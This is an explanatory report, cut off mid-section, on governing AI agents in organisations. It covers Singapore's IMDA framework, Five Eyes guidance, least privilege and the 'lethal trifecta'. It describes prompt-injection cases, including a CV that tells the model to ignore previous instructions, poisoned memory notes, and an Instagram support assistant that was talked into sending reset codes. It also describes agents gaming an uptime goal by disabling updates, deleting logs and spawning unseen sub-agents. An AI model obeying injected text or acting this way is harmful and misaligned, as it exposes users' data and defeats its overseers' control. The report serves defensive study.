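# Governing the deployment of AI agents in organisations: separating sensitive work, limiting permissions and assessing security

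## What AI agents are and what can go wrong when they are deployed

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and carries out steps towards a goal by using other software. A chatbot can explain why an invoice is overdue, but an agent with the right access can look up the invoice, compare it with the contract, write to the supplier and release the payment. Companies already use agents to write code, deal with customers and automate office work, and much of this work happens without a person watching each step.

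The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, and some software agents follow fixed rules. The agents that regulators are now concerned with run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can handle a loosely worded request that nobody programmed it for, but it can also misread the request or act on text from the wrong person. The organisation that uses an agent, called the deployer whether it built or bought the agent, therefore has to decide what the agent may access and what it may do on its own.

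### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into eight components. The central component is the model, which takes in and produces text. The other components either supply its input or act on its output. Instructions are standing orders in ordinary language that set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Planning is the model's trained ability to turn a goal into a list of steps.

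An agent acts through tools, which are functions or outside services that it can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software around the model (called the harness) runs the request, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. All of an agent's actions pass through the harness, which makes it a natural place to monitor and block them, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

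Protocols are shared standards for these connections. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for agents to reach tools. A company can offer its service to agents by running an MCP server, and agents that follow the protocol can then call the server's tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol similarly connects agents to each other. IMDA points out that an untrusted MCP server may contain code that sends copies of the user's data elsewhere.

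IMDA added the two remaining components, controls and logging, to its list when it revised the framework in May 2026. Controls include access restrictions, requirements for human approval, and guardrails, which are checks on an agent's behaviour before, during or after it acts. Many systems also join several agents together, with one supervising the others or each passing its output to the next. This lets a deployer give each agent a narrow set of tools, but it also means a mistake by one agent can spread to others.

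### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do, and IMDA distinguishes two sources of the difference, action-space and autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. These determine whether the agent can reach only a sealed test environment (a sandbox), the organisation's internal systems or the outside world, and whether it can change what it finds there or only read it. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much a person takes part. IMDA illustrates both with a software-engineering agent at four settings.

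| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Sees the list of files but needs approval to open any of them; cannot write to files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems |
| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but with human approval at each step, a fixed procedure, or both | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |

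An agent with read-only access to every file can expose what it reads but cannot break the product. One that can rewrite files, with a person approving each step, could break it, and how well the approval guards against this depends on how carefully that person checks.

Human involvement also varies by degree. At one end of IMDA's scale, a person reviews every action. Further along, the agent stops for approval at significant steps, such as a database write or a payment. Further still, it stops only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the far end, the agent runs unattended and someone may audit its work afterwards.

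Computer-use agents don't fit this scheme well. Their main tool is a computer with a browser, which lets them click and type wherever a person could, so a short list of tools can't describe their action space.

### Prompt injection

An agent reads text from many places, and outsiders write some of it. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text the model reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. The attacker can type the instructions into the system (direct injection) or leave them in a web page, a document or a tool's output for an agent to retrieve (indirect injection). In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an agent that manages an inbox reads an unknown sender's email containing hidden instructions, then gathers sensitive correspondence and forwards it to the attacker. Injected text can also remain in an agent's memory and affect its work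 long after the original source is gone.

Nobody has yet fixed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Security engineers tend to compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands where data is expected, such as in a web form. They solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's data apart, so the database engine can never run the data as a command.

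Language models offer no such separation. Instructions and data arrive as a single run of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark untrusted passages, or screen for known attacks. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but David C doubts that any of them will ever prevent injection completely, and advises against using a language model where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The argument is based on how the models work rather than on measured attack rates. It still gives deployers a sound worst case to plan for, in which an injection does whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

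### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If an attacker can sometimes steer an agent, the damage depends heavily on what the agent can access. Least privilege is the long-standing security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, but deployers easily break it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber security agencies wrote together, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

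A trusted program with more access than it needs can become a "confused deputy" when someone with less access tricks it into acting for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. According to Hardy, Tymshare's staff had allowed a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, to write files in its own directory, where it stored usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

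The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when someone added the extra permission. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, but no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name.

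An agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. Tymshare's engineers could change how their compiler handled its permissions, but a language model's developers cannot fully stop it from treating an outsider's text as an order. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical case. An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to the finance systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without question. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. With carefully worded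 requests, the attacker uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, without triggering an alert. Because the audit logs record these actions under the agent's trusted identity, they look legitimate and the fraud takes longer to detect.

Very little of this depends on how good the model is. Most of the harm was already possible before the attack, because the organisation had granted more access than the job needed and never reviewed it. The case also shows the problem with rating components one at a time. The tool was low-risk by itself, but it provided a way into an agent that could move money. The logs accurately record which agent made each payment, but not the person behind it.

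### Attacks, errors and overreach

An agent can do harm without any attacker. The agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. It meets its target but leaves the system exposed, a failure known as specification gaming. IMDA lists more ordinary mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, calling the wrong tool, or inventing a stock figure that causes later steps to order far too much. It puts overreach in a separate category, unauthorised actions, which includes going ahead without an approval that company policy requires. Its other categories are biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. A data breach can happen because an attacker extracts the data or because an agent fails to recognise it as sensitive.

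Different causes of failure need different controls. A filter that searches for hostile instructions would not help with the uptime agent, whose instructions were genuine. A better statement of the task, tests on everyday work, approval before drastic steps and a means of undoing them would help. Tests on everyday work reveal little about attacks, because an attacker chooses the input and can keep refining it. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may expose an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Deployers can also vet third-party tools and keep untrusted text away from powerful agents, though neither step would have caught the invented stock figure.

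Narrow permissions help in both situations. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The same request from a careless colleague acting in good faith would have destroyed the same evidence. Without permission to delete logs, the agent could not have done so for either person.

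### Who has written the guidance

The agencies' guidance appeared on 1 May 2026, or 30 April in Washington. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. Their countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The intended readers are governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies sort the dangers into five groups:

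- privilege risks, from agents with more access than they need
- design and configuration risks, from insecure set-up, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up
- behaviour risks, where an agent pursues its goal in unintended ways or an attacker manipulates it
- structural risks, where failures spread through connected agents and tools
- accountability risks, where nobody can trace why an action happened

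Their recommendations cover an agent's design, development, deployment and operation in turn, with a general warning to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The measures are not compulsory, and the NSA (2026) only "encouraged" organisations to adopt them when it announced the guidance.

Singapore's framework is older and more favourable to agents. The country's digital minister launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added case studies from firms such as the bank OCBC and the technology company Tencent. The case studies describe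 what the firms do but don't independently test whether it works. The framework has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the lawyer Chan notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In October, after an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian health database, a minister told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

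The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on 3 June 2026, drawing on discussions with security experts among its members and in the wider field. The brief addresses developers, deployers and users, and arranges its advice by layer: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, and the tools. It is a preliminary overview and is not binding. It describes agent security as a responsibility that developers share with deployers and users. That is reasonable, but the Forum's members build the models and have an interest in how much of the responsibility falls to them.

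### System-level and prompt-level controls

All three papers favour limits that do not depend on the model following its instructions. A prompt-level control is a limit stated only in those instructions, such as a sentence telling the agent never to pay more than $1,000. A system-level control is a limit that software outside the model enforces. For example, the payment system could reject any payment above $1,000, whatever the model requests.

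IMDA advises deployers to block a forbidden tool at the tool itself, and to build a required sequence of steps into the workflow instead of asking the agent to follow it. Attackers may get around a limit in the prompt, and the agent may in effect forget it. Prompts also vary from one user to the next, while a system rule can apply to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the same injection that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to data theft if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. The agencies call for constraints that agents cannot override and would bar agents from changing their own privileges. In August 2026, the UK's NCSC also told organisations not to rely solely on built-in safeguards, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*.

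System-level limits are also easier to check than instructions in a prompt. A deployer can attempt the forbidden action and see whether the software blocks it, as IMDA recommends. An agent may follow a prompt instruction in a hundred trials and break it in the next because the wording of the input has changed.

Hard limits work only where somebody can write the rule. IMDA accepts that a model may be better at detecting harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules. The Forum doubts that fixed rules alone can keep an agent both secure and useful, and suggests adding classifiers, which are models trained to flag attacks. For example, the procurement agent's job is to approve payments, so no access rule can separate a genuine approval from one that an attacker has arranged. A cap on the amount would limit the loss, but a person or a monitoring system would have to catch fraudulent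 payments below the cap.

The preference for system-level controls is based more on reasoning about how agents work than on trials comparing the two kinds of limit. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

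## Sorting workflows by sensitivity and risk

Testing cannot yet establish that an agent is secure, so it matters a great deal which work a deployer gives it. Deployers usually make this choice for a whole workflow, meaning a business process with its data, software and routine steps. A workflow is sensitive if it handles confidential or personal data, touches critical systems, or has effects that are serious or hard to undo. Payroll is clearly sensitive and booking meeting rooms usually isn't, but much office work falls in between.

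The two main sets of guidance differ on whether organisations should use agents for sensitive work. The six cyber security agencies advise against it, while Singapore's IMDA accepts it provided that deployers tighten the limits on agents as the risk rises.

### The dispute over sensitive work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, and that each tool, data source and memory store connected to it gives attackers another way in. Models also invent plausible information to fill gaps in their knowledge, which is dangerous in roles that require consistent accuracy. Some behaviour appears only once an agent is working with real systems, so an organisation cannot fully assess the risk before launch. Until security practices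 and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Yet the same guidance contains many controls for the kind of work this advice would exclude. The agencies tell operators to require human approval before high-impact actions such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. For high-stakes actions, they want several agents to agree and a person to approve. They recommend testing whether agents can evade security measures, "particularly in sensitive or high-impact systems". They also acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

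One way to reconcile the two is to treat the controls as a backstop for organisations that go further than advised, or whose agents stray from their tasks. Another is to treat the advice as a starting point, since the agencies conclude that organisations should deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. That wording suggests the limit is temporary, but the agencies do not say what would end it. Press accounts vary accordingly. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised the message as to use agents only where strictly necessary, while Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* softened "only" to "primarily".

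The agencies also do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". Read literally, the rule would bar an agent from almost any office inbox, because ordinary email contains personal data.

IMDA asks deployers to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits, and its general framework puts no category of data or action off limits. A deployer can reduce the risks by limiting the agent's tools, fixing the order of its steps, or requiring approval at certain points. IMDA considers it unworkable for people to watch every agent continuously at scale, so reviewers have to concentrate on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Some risk will remain, and IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether it can accept that risk, without suggesting a threshold.

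The agencies' rule requires a deployer to judge only how sensitive a task is, while IMDA's approach also requires it to judge how well its limits on the agent will hold. That is much harder to establish, and the deployer stands to save money if it decides the limits are good enough. However, the agencies' strict rule excludes uses in which an agent can only read confidential papers and draft something for a person to check. Neither side supports its position with figures on how agents have performed in sensitive and non-sensitive work.

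### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists five factors for each and illustrates them with pairs of cases.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance of error | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data |
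| Access to external systems | Uses sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to other companies' services |
| Scope of actions | Reads data through a few fixed tools | Changes data, or can operate any user interface |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Pulls action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
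| Exposure to external systems | Consults a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Browses the open web |
| Third-party operation | In-house agent, fully visible to the deployer | Vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | One agent working in sequence | Several agents deciding together and handing over tasks |

External access appears twice because it can let data leak and expose the agent to hostile text. Persistent memory makes access to sensitive data riskier, since the agent may carry the data from one session into another. IMDA also tells deployers to consider how many business processes rely on the agent and how critical those processes are. For example, an agent that only summarises meetings becomes more important if three departments start to act on its summaries.

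IMDA attaches no weights to the factors, so a deployer has to decide whether one bad score outweighs several good ones. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails using their account records. It has few tools, its task is simple and it follows a set procedure. It also reads text from strangers, sees personal data and sends messages out of the company. Averaging the ten scores could make this agent look like a moderate risk, even though the last three features are the ones an attacker would need to steal data. Deployers therefore need to look at combinations of factors. After sorting the work, they may also have to use technical controls to keep those features apart.

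The impact factors on the list are also easier to assess than the likelihood factors. A deployer can establish most of them by looking up the agent's permissions, listing the data it can reach and checking for backups. Likelihood depends on how a model will behave and who decides to attack it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the results of security evaluations can change with small changes in wording and from one scenario to the next. A low likelihood score is therefore a poor reason to give an agent a task whose failure would be disastrous.

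IMDA recommends threat modelling to make the estimates more concrete. The deployer works out the specific steps an attacker might take, and uses taint tracing to follow untrusted data through the system. A trace might show that text from a public web form eventually reaches an agent that can issue refunds.

### Three tiers of IT tickets at Dayos

The fullest example in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells Hero, a platform for agents that automate back-office work. Dayos replaced its own ServiceNow help-desk system with a Hero agent, which reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. The changeover took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

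Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

- Severity: how bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Reversibility: can someone undo the action?
- Oversight: is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores determined the tier, and the tier determined what the agent may do.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Types of ticket | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
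| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounting codes, corrections to data mappings between systems, failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

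In Tier 1, the agent proposes an action and the user confirms it or objects, and this repeats until the ticket is closed. The agent records how it classified the ticket, its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. For a Tier 2 ticket, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes up a proposed fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. Dayos says it may reconsider particular Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in live use.

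The scheme has strengths. People at Dayos ranked the ticket types before launch, instead of leaving the agent to weigh the risk each time, and they excluded a tenth of the work altogether. In effect, they applied the agencies' rule to that tenth and IMDA's approach to the rest.

The agent still reads each ticket and decides what kind it is, so a misread ticket can end up in the wrong tier. In a press release, Dayos (2026) said that access controls on Hero's tools block unauthorised calls regardless of the agent's reasoning. Such controls could stop a misread ticket from triggering a production deployment, but they would not stop the agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use, for example by resetting a password for an impostor.

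There is little evidence of how well the tiers work. IMDA gives the savings and the share of tickets in each tier, but no error rate, count of reversed actions or audit findings. Dayos charges $60,000 a year for the basic version of Hero and uses the case in its marketing. In another release, Dayos said the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously, whereas IMDA says Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets and is fully automated. If both figures are right, the agent closes about 36% of all tickets by itself. One of them may be loosely worded, but an outsider can't tell.

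### When an undone action still does harm

Access requests seem to be an exception to the case study's claim that errors in Tier 1 do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to the salary files, an administrator can withdraw it within minutes of noticing, but the employee will still know what colleagues earn and may have kept a copy.

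IMDA defines reversibility by whether someone can easily reverse the agent's changes to data and systems. By that definition, granting access is almost completely reversible. Reading a file changes nothing, so the definition does not cover disclosure. IMDA deals with disclosure under a separate factor, access to sensitive data, which Dayos's three questions do not mention. A careful scorer could still count disclosure under severity, but giving all access requests a single score would treat a shared calendar the same as the payroll database.

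The confirmation step offers little protection here, because the person who confirms the agent's proposal may well be the one who asked for the access. Granting access also normally means changing somebody's permissions, so it is unclear why access requests belong in Tier 1 when permission modifications belong in Tier 3. Perhaps Dayos automates only the access that company policy already allows for an employee's role, though the case study doesn't state this. The Tier 1 placement would then be much easier to defend.

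Password resets raise a similar problem. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general describes an AI-assisted support tool at Instagram that sent reset links to email addresses unconnected with the accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by pro-Iran hackers, of the attack. The attacker connected from near the target's home town, asked for a reset, and told the support assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. SecurityWeek reported that up to 20,225 people may have lost control of their accounts this way, though some of the resets may have come from the real owners.

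Meta cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity and choose new passwords. This reversed the resets but could not undo any reading of private messages, and Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen. According to Gizmodo, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. A fortnightly audit like the one at Dayos would have run three times in those 44 days and might have exposed the pattern sooner, though only after the first victims had lost their accounts.

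The comparison has limits. Dayos's agent serves the company's own staff, whereas Meta's tool served anyone who claimed to have lost an account. Meta also insisted that the tool had worked as intended and blamed separate code, which failed to check the email address against the one on file. Even if Meta is right, a reset was harmless only if the identity check worked.

Human help desks have made the same mistake. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleges that in August 2023 a hacker got into its network by persuading a help-desk worker at its contractor Cognizant to reset a password. Clorox had to suspend production and shipping, and Computer Weekly put the total cost at almost $400 million. The Record reported that Clorox claims $49 million for repairs and hundreds of millions for lost business. Cognizant denies responsibility and says that Clorox hired it for a narrow range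 of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, according to Carrier Management (2025). The case involved no AI agent, which suggests that "low severity" is a doubtful label for password resets whether a person or an AI agent carries them out.

The harm an action could do before anyone notices it is a better measure of risk than whether someone can undo it. Dayos could also split its broad ticket types. Resetting an ordinary account after a second identity check might stay in Tier 1, while a request to open personnel files would go to whoever is responsible for those files.

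### Sensitive work under limits at OCBC and MSD

The Singapore bank OCBC uses an agent on work that the agencies' advice would rule out. Its private-banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, must establish how a client became rich and record this in a "source of wealth" memo. Relationship managers and compliance staff compile the memo from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. According to IMDA, the bank's agents now extract the figures from these documents and draft the memo, following internal guidelines and benchmarks.

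The bank made the work acceptable by limiting what the agents can do with the data. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting, drafting or checking, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. The agents cannot make decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. People review the output at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and a designated reviewer gives final approval.

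These limits sharply reduce the harm an agent could do directly, but the data is just as sensitive and the draft still influences the reviewer. A reviewer may not notice that a fluent memo leaves out an awkward loan. The documents also come from the client, who has an interest in the result and could hide instructions in them, like the job applicant with the doctored CV. IMDA lists greater consistency and less manual work as the bank's objectives, but does not say how far the bank has achieved them or how often reviewers correct a draft.

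The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents instead of individual tasks. It has about 75,000 employees and uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols, among other things. MSD distinguishes five levels of agency, based on factors that include the agent's permitted actions, the data it can use and the extent of human oversight. The level determines how much scrutiny a project receives before it goes ahead:

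- At the lower levels, projects pass through a quick, lightweight process.
- At the middle levels, they go through MSD's established AI impact assessment.
- At the higher levels, they go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate.

MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels of autonomy. It is building software that checks agents' actions against policy as they run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place. This is sounder than granting autonomy on the promise of adding a control later.

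MSD also has a default rule that agents built into other companies' software must stay inside their vendor's own product. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly there, but MSD reasons that nobody has exhaustively tested how the agent acts across several companies' systems. The rule doesn't depend on a score, so it still protects MSD if somebody has underestimated an agent's risk. As with OCBC, IMDA describes the arrangement but doesn't report results.

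### OpenClaw and unfinished software

Singapore's advice on one agent, OpenClaw, comes close to the agencies' position. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project, appeared in November 2025 and spread very quickly. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) notes that by default the agent has all the privileges of the user account that installed it. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and more than 10 critical.

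IMDA advises organisations not to use the open-source version in mission-critical environments, including core production systems and any system that handles sensitive data. It advises individuals not to use it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. IMDA also warns against installing it on a main work computer that holds sensitive data, and prefers a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) repeated the warning about sensitive systems and added that organisations should check for themselves whether hardened variants, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, meet their security requirements.

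Immature software is therefore a reason to exclude work that IMDA might otherwise allow. A well-tested agent with tight permissions and a fresh installation of OpenClaw could score the same for autonomy and task complexity, but only the well-tested agent is suitable for work with customer records. None of the ten factors in IMDA's general framework directly addresses software maturity, though a deployer could take it into account when estimating likelihood.

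For everything else, IMDA recommends "graduated autonomy", in which OpenClaw fully automates low-risk activities but needs approval for high-stakes or irreversible ones. Its examples of actions that need approval include financial transactions, although it also tells individuals to keep OpenClaw away from these. The agencies' guidance is awkward in the same way, because it generally excludes some work and then sets out controls for it. IMDA and the agencies probably expect some users to ignore the exclusions.

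IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access and some freedom to be useful, and that both make it more dangerous. It asks only that users accept this danger deliberately, rather than by leaving the default settings unchanged.

### Where sorting fails

Sorting records one at a time can miss what they reveal together. A list of room bookings, a travel calendar and a set of supplier invoices might each seem harmless, but someone who had all of them could work out that the finance director has been meeting a rival's lawyers. An agent is useful partly because it brings such records together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agent systems are attractive targets because they accumulate users' prompts, company documents and passwords for other services.

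Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that also contributed a case to IMDA's framework, deliberately combines data by giving its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible. This lets them, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade would disrupt a marketing event. Its public-facing agent uses a separate, smaller data set, but the internal agents choose what goes into it, so the company relies on them to recognise sensitive information. Employees vet messages from outsiders before the public agent sees them, though Stability expects to drop this check as the agent improves.

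Instructions can combine in the same way. IMDA describes an attacker who plants two notes in OpenClaw's memory at different times. The first is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is an instruction to export any such collection to an external backup. Either could seem reasonable on its own. When the agent next prepares a report, it follows both and sends the company's financial data to the attacker.

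An approved task can also become riskier over time. Agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that their operators cannot see. The agencies recommend mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself, including fixed limits on the steps it can plan and regular checks of its current goals against the approved ones.

People also cause drift, often by adding something convenient. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. Someone connects a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's stored authorisations to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Any rating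 made before the component was added would not cover the changed system.

IMDA recommends that deployers define in advance which events will trigger a new review, such as a model update, a modified tool, a change in the business, unusual behaviour or a new legal requirement. Under its guidance, minor changes such as refinements to a prompt can go through a lighter process, while a new model or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy should get a full review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions should get an immediate new risk assessment. These categories can overlap. Changing "draft a reply" to "send a reply" alters one word of a prompt, but it also removes the human check if the agent has an email tool. Dayos mentions reassessment only as a way to automate more of Tier 3, and gives no trigger for moving a ticket type into a stricter tier.

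The most basic weakness is that no deployer in these cases has published a comparison of its risk scores with what later happened. Such a comparison would not be difficult to set up. For each tier, a company could record how often the agent made a mistake, how long people took to notice, whether they could fully repair it and what it cost. If mistakes in the "low severity" tier cost more than those in the tier above, the company would know it had sorted the work wrongly.

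Rare, serious errors would still be hard to rule out. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 1,000 tickets without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000. A company that handles 10,000 such tickets a year could therefore have as many as 30 serious errors a year. This estimate also assumes that future tickets will resemble past ones, but an attacker will try to write tickets that differ from them.

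### When an ordinary program is the better choice

Before choosing a tier for a task, a deployer can ask whether the task needs an agent. IMDA accepts that some tasks are better suited to deterministic workflows, which are programs that follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and suggest that organisations look for low-value processes to reduce or abolish.

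An ordinary program is usually the better choice if the input has a fixed form, someone can write down the rule, and a wrong answer would do serious harm. Checking an invoice total against a purchase order and resetting a password both meet these conditions. A conventional reset page requires a second proof of identity and sends a link to the address already on file. It doesn't need to interpret free text, so an attacker can't redirect the link by wording a request cleverly. Its programmers can still make mistakes, and Meta says the fault at Instagram was in conventional code. But a tester can find a missing check of that kind with a single attempt, and programmers can fix it permanently.

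Agents are more useful where the input is too varied for fixed rules, as with a client's financial papers or the logs of a failed connection. Even there, deterministic software can do part of the job. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires by searching a client's policies and past answers. Early versions sometimes relied on expired documents. The developers labelled each document with its version and expiry date, and software now passes the agent only the current and relevant ones, rather than the agent being told to check the dates. IMDA reports that the agent cut more than 100 hours of manual work at a Hong Kong financial institution to 15 minutes, but does not say how accurate the answers were.

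The agencies' advice therefore has a narrower scope than it first appears. They describe agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but a conventional program can often do repetitive, well-defined work more cheaply and predictably. Agents improve most on conventional software when a task requires interpreting messy material, which in many organisations includes contracts, complaints and medical or financial records. A deployer that follows the strict rule will have to turn down some of the most valuable uses, while one that allows them needs limits that still hold when its risk scores are wrong.

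## Keeping private data, untrusted content and outside actions apart

An agent that answers customers' emails can read strangers' text, open private records and send messages out. Together, these abilities could let an attacker steal data by putting instructions in an email. Engineers cannot rely on the model to ignore such instructions, so they try to design systems in which no single agent has all three abilities, or in which ordinary software checks any action that combines them.

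### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model
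- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

The untrusted content brings in the attacker's instructions, and the external communication carries the private data out. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. Deployers can easily overlook some of the ways data gets out. An agent can put a customer's details in the address of a web page it requests, an image it loads or a link it offers the user to click. A single tool may supply all three elements. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

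Willison has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Vendors have usually fixed reported exploits by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this when a deployer connects one company's email tool to another's web browser, so the deployer has to check the combination.

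Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something such as a file, a booking or an account. B and C are broader than the matching items on Willison's list, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that can delete a production database has both B and C even if it cannot send data out. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which does not contain the earlier text.

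### An email assistant under each pair

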